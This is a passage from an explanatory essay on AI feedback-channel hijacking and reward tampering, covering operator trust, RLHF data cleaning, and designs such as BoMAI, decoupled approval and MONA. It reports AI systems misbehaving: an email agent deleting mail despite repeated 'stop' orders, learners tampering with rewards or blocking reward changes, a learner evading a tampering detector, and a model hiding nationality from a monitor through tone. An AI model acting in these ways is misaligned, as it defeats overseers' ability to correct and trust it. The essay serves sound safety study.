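An operator whose corrections keep disappearing may try to vouch for them by typing "This is really me, and I mean it." Yudkowsky considered programmers who tell their AI that their statements are reliable. He saw nothing wrong with the circularity as long as the claim is true. But untrustworthy programmers might type the same thing, so the claim can't remove a suspicion that the AI has from elsewhere. If the AI learns enough about human nature to see at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers overstate everything, nothing they type will make it more than 99.8% sure of what they tell it, unless it finds some other reason to trust them.

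An operator who types "this is really me" can even make the learner more suspicious, because real operators seldom feel the need to say so. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder is at the terminal. If operators type the sentence in 20% of sessions and intruders in 80%, reading it lowers the odds that the operator is genuine from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and the learner's confidence drops from 90% to 69%. If both were equally likely to type it, the sentence would not change the learner's confidence.

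Emphasis has the same weakness. If programmers claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, Yudkowsky expects the AI to read "99%" as 95% from then on. Honest mistakes do limited damage, because an error about one subject is only weak evidence of errors about others. A deliberate lie does much more damage, because an AI that catches its programmers lying about something basic has to doubt their assurances that they can be trusted and whatever they told it about detecting lies.

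Google's Gemini 3 provided a harmless example in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles and images. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model responded that he had generated them with AI and pointed out supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that its search tool was off. Once he turned it on, the model could look up the date for itself and accepted that it was 2025.

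A learner may reject a correction even when a second channel supports it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post about the same model's written reasoning a few months later, quotes it dismissing search results from 2026 as simulated. The model took the current date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. It still nearly always reached a sensible answer. One commenter wondered whether the habit was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. That is only a guess, but the more firmly a learner rejects unlikely claims from strangers, the harder it becomes for the operator to convince it of an unlikely claim that is true.

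Yudkowsky's suggested answer is a rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. If the programmers' thinking is so bad that the AI should ignore them, then the AI's goals and methods of reasoning, which came from that thinking, are just as suspect. At the waterworks, a learner inclined to write off the operator as unreliable would also have to doubt its own idea of a good summary, which it learned from the operator. He admits that the rule is flawed, because every cause has its own causes and the chain has no natural end. The rule also helps only against wholesale distrust, since a learner can trust the operator in general and still delete today's "stop".

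### Honest argument or manipulation

The hardest messages to filter are sincere ones that somebody else has influenced. Suppose the operator types that summaries should no longer name the technicians who caused faults, because public blame is unfair. The operator may have decided this after thinking it over at the weekend, or a contractor with a poor record may have persuaded them with a series of AI-written emails. In both cases the operator would type the same message and sincerely mean it.

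Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, raised this problem in an online exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which automated systems read people's messages before they do and tell them what effect each message is meant to have. Dai asked how such a system could tell an ordinary conversation about ethics from one in which the sender's AI picks every sentence to convert the reader to some ideology.

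The best filter Dai could think of would model what the sender might naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in ways nobody predicted. A sender's own AI might then warn that expressing a new opinion would raise the risk of being blocked. Dai feared that moral progress would come to depend on what the filters expected rather than on what people had worked out. If the models behind the filters were poor, people might be unable to work together to improve them, because any proposed improvement could be an attack.

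Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects instead of guessing whether the sender had been compromised. If the message leads the reader to a false conclusion, the system should explain the error. If it contains a threat, the system should help the reader respond as they would wish. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker can foresee that an email will push the operator towards some opinion, an equally capable learner can foresee it too, and can treat that opinion as weaker evidence of what the operator would conclude on careful reflection. An attacker who knows no more than the learner therefore can't move the learner's estimate of that conclusion in a predictable direction.

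Christiano also considered an attacker who drafts several natural messages and sends only the most persuasive. If natural messages move the reader by amounts that vary around zero in a bell curve, the best of ten will on average move the reader about 1.5 standard deviations towards the attacker's conclusion. About one natural message in sixteen does as much by chance, so a single such message doesn't prove an attack. The chance that ten natural messages in a row would average that much is less than one in a million. Christiano expected a defender to notice such a pattern after a few messages and discount later ones.

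But ten honest messages in support of a sound conclusion would push the same way. Christiano acknowledged that the defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive but hasn't seen the drafts the attacker threw away, so it can't tell whether the messages are suspiciously persuasive or the conclusion is right. Dai's example was a philosophical mistake that neither the reader nor the reader's AI could detect, and Christiano had no filter for that. He thought the problem would arise only when the right answer depended on what other people knew. He hoped people could put off such questions during a dangerous period by telling their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good.

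That advice is hard to follow at the waterworks because the learner has only one operator. If it stops treating the operator's messages as evidence about what is good, it cannot learn that the summaries should change.

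## What is lost when feedback data are cleaned?

An operator can notice and complain when their "stop" disappears. But most feedback sits in a file before anyone decides how far to trust it, and by then the people who typed it are no longer around. Engineers therefore need a general assumption about how raters make mistakes. They usually assume that raters mostly choose what they prefer and sometimes make random mistakes.

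### Noise in a choice between two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A reward model predicted those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the total reward it predicted over each clip. Under this formula, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people's error rate never falls to zero, however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes P(A), the predicted chance of choosing clip A, to

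$$P'(A)=0.9\,P(A)+0.05$$

The allowance works as a mild filter. The table shows the probability the model assigns to an answer that contradicts it, and how strongly one such answer pushes the model to narrow the gap, with 1 as the maximum.

| Gap in predicted reward | Chance of a contradicting answer, without and with the allowance | Push from that answer, without and with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
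| 2 | 12%, 16% | 0.88, 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.7%, 5.6% | 0.99, 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.005%, 5.0% | 1.00, 0.0008 |

With the allowance, the model largely ignores the answers it rated least likely. This is sensible if those answers are slips, but correcting a model that is confidently wrong would take a great many contradictory answers.

The assumption seems to have worked well enough for these tasks. On the robot tasks, people's choices were between half as useful and fully as useful as error-free choices that a program generated from the true reward. On most of the Atari games, people's choices did as well as the program's or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that errors and inconsistency between raters may explain the difference. They also left out any pair that the rater called impossible to compare, so the reward model never learned which pairs those were.

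### Errors that lean one way

Suppose the operator at the waterworks prefers the shorter of two summaries 60% of the time, and 15% of the recorded choices are wrong. If the errors are random, short summaries win 57% of the recorded comparisons. If all the errors favour long summaries, because the long one always appears on the left and the operator clicks left when hurried, short summaries win only 45%. Chance could easily shift either figure by 5 points with 100 comparisons, but typically by only half a point with 10,000. More data would therefore help the system identify the operator's real preference if the errors are random, but would strengthen the wrong conclusion if they all favour long summaries.

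Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that enough comparisons will rank options by their average value if the errors in people's valuations of every option come independently from the same reasonably ordinary distribution. The guarantee does not hold if some options have more error than others, or a different kind of error.

### What a backspace means

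Some people who can't use a keyboard type by looking at words on a screen. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, built an interface for them that learns from backspaces. A webcam photographs the user's eyes, and the interface types one of eight words on display. If the user deletes the word, the interface records a reward of 0, and otherwise a reward of 1. A neural network learns to predict that reward, and the interface chooses a word u with probability

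$$\pi(u\mid x)\;\propto\;p(r=1\mid x,u)\;\bar\pi(u\mid x)$$

where x is the photograph, π̄ is the original gaze tracker's guess and p is the predicted chance that the user will let the word stand. The user does no extra work, since people delete mistakes anyway.

In a test with twelve people, the original tracker became less accurate during the session, perhaps because their heads moved or the light changed, while the learning version's accuracy stayed steady. The learning version did better for ten of the twelve. In a pilot with one person who had a brain implant, it chose the intended action 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% when the same brain signals were replayed through a fixed interface.

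Gao and colleagues assume that a backspace means the machine chose the wrong word. It could also mean that the user looked at the wrong word, or that the word was right but the user thought of a better one. In the study, participants deleted wrong words and kept right ones in 98.6% of interactions. But the researchers had told participants which words to select, which gave them no reason to change their minds.

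Backspaces become a less reliable sign of machine error as the interface improves. Suppose that in ordinary writing people delete 98% of wrong words and 10% of right ones. If the interface chooses the right word 80% of the time, about 71% of backspaces follow a machine error. If that rises to 98%, only about 17% do.

This does little harm if people reconsider all words equally often, because they will still keep right words much more often than wrong ones. But someone who often types "useless" and then softens it would teach the interface that they seldom mean "useless". An engineer could keep "useless" available by discarding backspaces on words the tracker identified with high confidence, but this would also discard the backspaces that reveal high-confidence mistakes made after the user has shifted in their chair.

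### The case for cleaning

Some feedback is worthless, such as ratings from paid raters who click through without reading, or spam submitted by programs. Some people also deliberately give false ratings to change a model's behaviour, which is called data poisoning. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary raters have a milder incentive to misreport. The usual fitting method ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called Borda count, under which voters can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely.

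Carelessness among raters is common enough to matter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study that removed 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, the rater had failed an attention check, or something else looked abnormal. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again. They chose the same answer as before in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in a public dataset where someone scored the same answer twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. These people may have been careless or changed their minds, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

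The best evidence for cleaning comes from Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, who compared 13 methods on four datasets. The most consistent method used a committee of six reward models and removed every choice that most of them voted against. Another version reversed those choices instead. A separate reward model then scored the answers of language models trained on each version of the data:

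| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect choices removed | Suspect choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect choices helped on every dataset, but reversing them did harm on three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect items from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, which reversing the choice couldn't fix. Some of the suspect choices were correct. Results also depended heavily on the method, and on UltraFeedback only 3 of the 13 methods raised the average score.

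A better filter can reverse choices more safely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people agreed with 86% of the choices a pair of reward models kept and 92% of its reversals. With one weaker reward model, the figures were 69% and 57%. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer support system in which a language model removed 14.3% of the staff's annotations, which improved recall in document search by 3.8 percentage points. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), filtering raised average reward by over 10%, although the users were simulated.

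These gains are substantial, but Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many good ratings their filters discard, because nobody has a list of the correct ratings. The filter consisted of reward models, and they scored the results with a reward model too. If all of these models share the majority's taste, discarding the minority's choices will look like an improvement. In a second test, GPT-4o compared answers and also favoured the cleaned data. It agreed well with human judgments on a sample of 50, but that sample came from one dataset, and agreement with a few judges is weak evidence about what other groups would want.

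### When conflicting ratings are both right

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) explains that methods that treat disagreement as noise assume one true answer lies behind all the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where this assumption is false. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

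Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit is then

$$0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 20=3.2$$

yet mentioning the grant loses 80% of the comparisons. Every rating is sincere and correctly recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income "hidden context", meaning information that affects the ratings but isn't available to the reward model. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A comparison doesn't record how much the person cared.

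Cleaning can make the loss worse. When users split 80–20 between two answers, a reward model fitted to their choices scores the answers about 1.4 apart, which still implies that a fifth of users disagree. If a filter removes the minority's choices first, the remaining choices are unanimous, and the gap keeps growing until something else in the training limits it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. In their dataset, some choices reflected which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the model was not given labels separating the two. They tested it on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the new model when each answer was scored by the bottom of its range. Accuracy at recognising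 helpful answers fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement depended on the conflict between the ratings, which gave helpful but harmful answers a wide range, so filtering out that conflict would have removed the sign that an answer might be harmful.

Hidden context can affect a single operator's feedback too. Suppose the operator wants a long summary on Mondays, after a weekend away, and a short one on the other four working days. If the learner's data don't include the date, a fifth of the scores will seem to contradict the rest. A filter that removes inconsistent scores will delete Monday's, and the learner will write short summaries every Monday while confidently predicting that the operator likes them.

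### Whose ratings disappear

Real disagreement often follows a pattern. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied a dataset of 20,148 posts, each of which three people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed about nearly half the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

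The raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two raters labeled one of these borderline posts differently, their highlights overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases. This suggests that they often noticed the same things but applied different thresholds. With only three raters per post, though, Muhumuza and colleagues can't rule out that a rater made a mistake in any particular case.

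A model that learned from majority votes was right on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a narrow majority is an unreliable guide to the right answer. Training a second model on the actual split between raters didn't significantly help. A third model, which learned each rater's habits separately and averaged its predictions, was even less accurate on disputed posts, but it was less confident when it was wrong about borderline ones. Keeping disagreement in the data therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate model.

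It helped more in an experiment by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to questions related to gender, then trained seven models on the ratings. These are the average changes in how toxic the models' answers were, where a larger negative number is better:

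| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was presumably small, which may explain much of its poor result. The amount of data is less likely to explain the difference between averaging and majority voting, since both produce one rating per answer. One rater's strong objection still affects an average, but it does not affect a majority vote when the other raters outnumber that rater.

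The ratings also varied by who gave them. For example, men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. If most raters were men, a majority vote would tend to discard women's objections.

Raters can also approve of several answers at once. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 questions, with three people judging each question. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority approval, so keeping only one winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The study was small and trained no model. A reward model might score the second answer only slightly below the winner, which would lose less information than discarding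 it.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. To train a separate reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the members' choices that conflict with a general reward model's scores, since these are meant to capture what distinguishes the group. Yeh and Li's committee would probably discard many of the same choices as unreliable. Whether these choices are errors or the most useful part of the data depends on whom the model is for.

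Filters that learn from earlier feedback can also preserve the effects of past manipulation. Suppose the waterworks uses a reward model trained on last year's scores to decide which of this year's scores are reliable. If last year's learner had flattered the operator into giving high scores, the filter would treat honest low scores as errors. The learner's past behaviour would then partly determine which feedback counted, which is a form of channel hijacking even if every new score is honest.

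### Instructions lost in a summary

Feedback can also disappear while a model is in use. Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her email, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the software lost that instruction when it condensed a long conversation, and the agent deleted her email. Her screenshot, which Willison describes, shows her typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, while the agent keeps issuing commands to delete old messages.

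Yue's posts and screenshot are good evidence that the agent ignored her, but the explanation for why it did so is her own diagnosis. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that her trial on the practice inbox had gone well for weeks, which fits that diagnosis. Someone else suspected that other stored instructions had told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had already deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find and hadn't worked that part out.

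Repeated condensing increases the risk of losing an instruction. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a particular instruction, the instruction has a 74% chance of surviving six. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a conversation with Claude models that ran to over 6,000 messages. The app had condensed it at least six times. After one of these summaries, Claude Opus 5.5 no longer knew about some recent events in the story they were writing, and guessed one of them wrongly.

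The app was supposed to keep a full transcript that the model could consult, but the older part was missing. When the model tried to read the earlier messages, it reported finding only "content redacted". A safety filter had flagged the conversation, and the app hadn't told the user. EshAlora had to retell the important events. This is one user's account, and it partly relies on the model's description of its own tools, but it shows how a filter can block the original messages when a faulty summary makes them necessary.

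### Orders that look like attacks

To guard against prompt injection, developers try to make agents ignore instructions in web pages, files and other people's emails. But a genuine order can resemble an attack, especially if it contains pasted text, changes the task abruptly or tells the model to disregard earlier instructions.

There is little public evidence about how often models reject genuine orders for this reason. The *Who Said What* test gives some cause for concern, because a message's style could mislead models about who had sent it. A model that judges orders by whether they sound like the user could reject real ones as well as accept forged ones. As with the stray "stop", the learner also has to consider how often each kind of message occurs. It should be less suspicious of what the operator types than of incoming email, where attacks should be more common.

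Suppose the operator at the waterworks pastes a line from the new manager's email: "Leave out repaired faults from today and disregard earlier instructions." The learner classifies the line as planted text and ignores it without comment. The next morning, the operator sees repaired faults in the summary and can't tell whether the learner forgot the order or rejected it. Repeating the order would help if the learner had forgotten it, but a learner that suspected an attack might treat the repetition as further evidence of one.

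## Which designs remove the motive to take over the channel?

A filter has to catch a forged message after it is sent, so it would be better if the learner had nothing to gain by forging one. Everitt and Hutter's ban on actions with suspicious rewards was one attempt at this, but it needs a learner that can keep and compare two sets of beliefs. Other designs change which rewards the learner counts, or which of its actions the operator rates.

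### The operator in a locked room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a learner called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It prints text on a screen, and an operator types text back along with a score between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and the operator sits with it in a sealed room. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode, which is the run of turns over which the learner adds up its reward, and then opens the door. Any remaining turns score 0. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

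BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode and ignores all later ones. Suppose an episode has 20 turns, and after the eighth the learner persuades the operator to go out and arrange for it to receive perfect scores for ever. When the operator opens the door, the learner gets 0 for the other 12 turns, and anything the operator does outside can affect only later episodes. In the earlier arithmetic, a long horizon could make up for what the learner lost through a takeover, but here the rewards that count stop before a takeover of the outside world can begin.

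The argument works only if the learner understands where its reward comes from, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it might not. The scores stay in the computer's memory after the door opens. The learner might believe that its reward is the stored number rather than the typed one, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. As in the magic-box argument, faithful scoring can't rule out that belief.

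Their remedy is to bias the learner against the stored-number theory from the start. BoMAI considers a huge number of possible models of the world, each of them a program, and gives each a starting weight proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where ℓ is the amount of memory the program may use to work out what happens during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which reward depends only on the room can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model in which reward depends on what the operator does afterwards has to work out those events before it can predict the reward, which should take more memory. With β at 0.5, needing 20 extra bits makes a model about a million times less plausible.

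Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle on harmless models, in which its actions can't raise the current episode's reward by way of the outside world. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes. The safety proof needs three assumptions:

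1. The real world and the mentor's way of choosing are among the possibilities BoMAI considers.
2. Every sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind needs more memory than the true model.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. To support it, Cohen and colleagues examined programs that had scored above the median on a public set of learning tasks, and found that the programs for larger environments used more memory. This is some evidence that larger worlds take more memory to model, but it doesn't establish that every harmful model would need more memory than the true one.

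The proof also doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A smaller β makes the harmful models less likely, but the learner then needs more evidence before it accepts any model as large as the true one. No computer could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times.

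The largest gap is that BoMAI can still influence the operator, who sits in front of its screen and types the score it maximizes. The highest-scoring answer is therefore the most convincing one, which is correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this fault by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be bad, operators can return to the room better informed and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

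The BoMAI paper takes seriously the possibility that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator types a 1. It answers that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. This is a reasonable answer for an operator who stays calm and realizes this in time, but it doesn't help with an operator who comes to like BoMAI and gives it a 1 at every turn. That is also channel hijacking, and locking the room doesn't weaken the motive for it.

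The design would also be inconvenient at the waterworks. Somebody would have to carry the fault reports in, and the learner could never read a sensor or write to a technician by itself, which is the sort of work people increasingly want AI systems to do.

### Judging plans by the present reward program

Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, consider a learner that is out in the world and can reach the program that computes its reward. They credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with one remedy, which he proposed in 2007 for machines that could rewrite any of their own code. The learner judges every future it imagines by the reward program it has now. At time k, an ordinary learner maximises the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's learner maximises the second:

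$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here S is the state of the world at time t, and Θ is the reward program, either the one in force at time t or the one in force now. Installing a program that gives everything a 10 raises the first sum but not the second, because the old program still scores the states in the second. This turns Yudkowsky's remark that a planner judges the future by its present goals into a design rule.

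Everitt and colleagues check such rules with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the waterworks, one chain of arrows would run from the learner's action on Monday to the state of the waterworks on Tuesday, and then to Tuesday's reward. The operator wants the learner to earn its reward this way. Another chain would run from Monday's action to Tuesday's reward program, and then to Tuesday's reward. A learner can have a motive to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain from one of the learner's actions to a reward the learner is maximising. An ordinary learner may therefore have a motive to change the program.

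If Monday's program does all the scoring, the arrow from Tuesday's program to the reward disappears, but a longer causal chain remains. Monday's action can affect Tuesday's program, which affects what the learner does on Tuesday. That in turn affects the state of the waterworks on Wednesday, which Monday's program scores.

Suppose Monday's program gives 1 point for each complete list of faults, and the new manager is about to install a program that rewards three-line summaries instead. Ten days of work remain. A learner that takes the longer chain into account foresees that it will write a three-line summary each day under the new program, which earns 0 points under Monday's program. It blocks the manager because it can then write a complete list each day and earn 10 points.

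The designers can instead build the learner to plan as if it will keep writing complete lists whatever happens to the program. It then expects 10 points either way, so it has no reason to interfere. When the new program arrives, the learner starts planning by it and writes three lines.

Everitt and colleagues work out what ideal agents would do in their gridworld, where the reward program wrongly favours rocks until the agent passes the user. An ordinary agent changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that takes future changes to the program into account avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes doesn't avoid the user or alter the program, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

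An agent of this last kind won't protect its program from accidents or intruders either. Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether designers care more about that protection or about being able to change the program. They also assume the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the program, the agent might rewrite it to look cooperative.

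The remedy needs a program that can judge imagined futures. Typed scores can't do this, because nobody can apply a 3 typed on Monday to a summary the learner might write on Friday. The waterworks would have to fit a reward model to the operator's scores, and the learner could still exploit the model's mistakes. It could also falsify what the program reads, for example by deleting faults from the database. To address the falsification, Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than from its observations. The program must then interpret those beliefs correctly.

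They also discuss learners whose goal their own actions can't influence. One version pursues the reward program that the user would have arrived at if the learner had followed some fixed, harmless policy. At the waterworks, the goal might be set by what the operator would have typed after reading only plain lists of faults. Flattering the real operator wouldn't help the learner, because the imagined operator never sees the flattery.

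But such a learner can miss real corrections. Suppose it tries a new layout, which prompts the operator to type "put the valves first". An operator who had read only plain lists might never have thought of that, so the learner would ignore the request. A learner that treats messages as evidence has a similar weakness, since it learns nothing from a message it wrongly judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest building these learners so that they don't resist changes to how they learn. If a learner started to ignore its operator, the operator could then switch it to following the current reward program.

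### Rating an action the learner didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a training method from the idea of hearing about one state while in another. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor to rate the other, k. The rating expresses approval of the action with all its likely consequences, so the learner only has to maximise the rating for the present step. Under the training rule, the learner's settings θ then change by

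$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

where α is a small number that sets the size of the change, d̃ is the recorded rating, and π(k | s) is the probability that the learner picks k in situation s. A high rating makes the rated action more likely. The action that the learner carried out doesn't appear in the rule.

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount, c, to the rating of any action. Since the learner draws the two actions independently, c is unrelated to k, and its average effect on training is

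$$\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0$$

The second factor is zero because probabilities have to add up to 1, so training can't make every action more likely at once.

Suppose the waterworks learner has two possible actions. It can write a decent summary, which the operator would rate 5, or it can write a hurried one, which the operator would rate 3, and alter the score program to add 4 points to every rating that day. With ordinary training, the learner records a 5 for the first action and a 7 for the second, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, if it tampers one day in ten, the average rating of each action rises by 0.4. The first action still averages 5.4 and the second 3.4, so tampering becomes rarer.

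If the alteration instead raises only the ratings of proposals to tamper, those ratings would average 3 + 4p, where p is how often the learner tampers, compared with 5 for the decent summary. Training would still discourage tampering while p was below one half, but would encourage it above that. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can work despite such actions if they are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

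The researchers tested the method in REALab, the simulated room where the distance between two blocks stores the feedback. The learner collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if recorded and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
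|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward, out of the learner's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the ideal, and its 6% presumably comes from accidental collisions with blocks. Much of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead. A learner trained that way didn't look for the blocks, but it threw the ones it came across while gathering apples. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. In a second version of the experiment, with a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

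These results are encouraging, especially as REALab doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption behind the proof. However, each figure averages only two training runs, and the supervisor was a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. A person would find the job harder, because they would have to judge actions without ever seeing the results.

In tests by Uesato and colleagues, the detector caught all the tampering by an ordinary learner that it had not seen before. But a learner that trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The researchers conclude that detectors work best alongside methods that don't reward undetected tampering.

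With decoupling, the learner at the waterworks might write two drafts, send one to the technicians and ask the operator to rate the other. If tampering with the score program raised all of that day's ratings equally, decoupling would cancel the effect. But if the draft being rated flatters the operator, the flattery raises that draft's rating, and decoupling doesn't prevent this.

### One step at a time

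Some takeovers need several steps. On Monday, the learner might suggest that the operator score its summaries against a checklist of five items. From Tuesday on, its summaries cover only those five items. With ordinary training, the high scores later in the week also strengthen its habit of suggesting checklists.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training the learner on each step separately. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the learner picks the action a that maximises

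$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Monday's suggestion then earns only what the operator thought of it on Monday. Using the same kind of diagram as Everitt and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner has no incentive to control any state or reward after the present step. It does still have an incentive to make the overseer think well of the present step.

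In the first MONA experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had initially told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to learn much.

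In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the nationality to itself through tone, summarising the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

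In the third experiment, the learner was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. A learner that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score more than once. A learner that looked one step ahead, guided by good approval, did the task as intended.

The results depend on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval. The hidden signals about nationality came back, because the learner could now earn approval by influencing the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should reflect how good a step looks to the overseer, not how it turned out. This would be awkward at the waterworks, where the best evidence against Monday's summary may be a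 leak on Thursday that the summary didn't mention. The operator could use the leak to judge later summaries better, but shouldn't go back and lower Monday's score.

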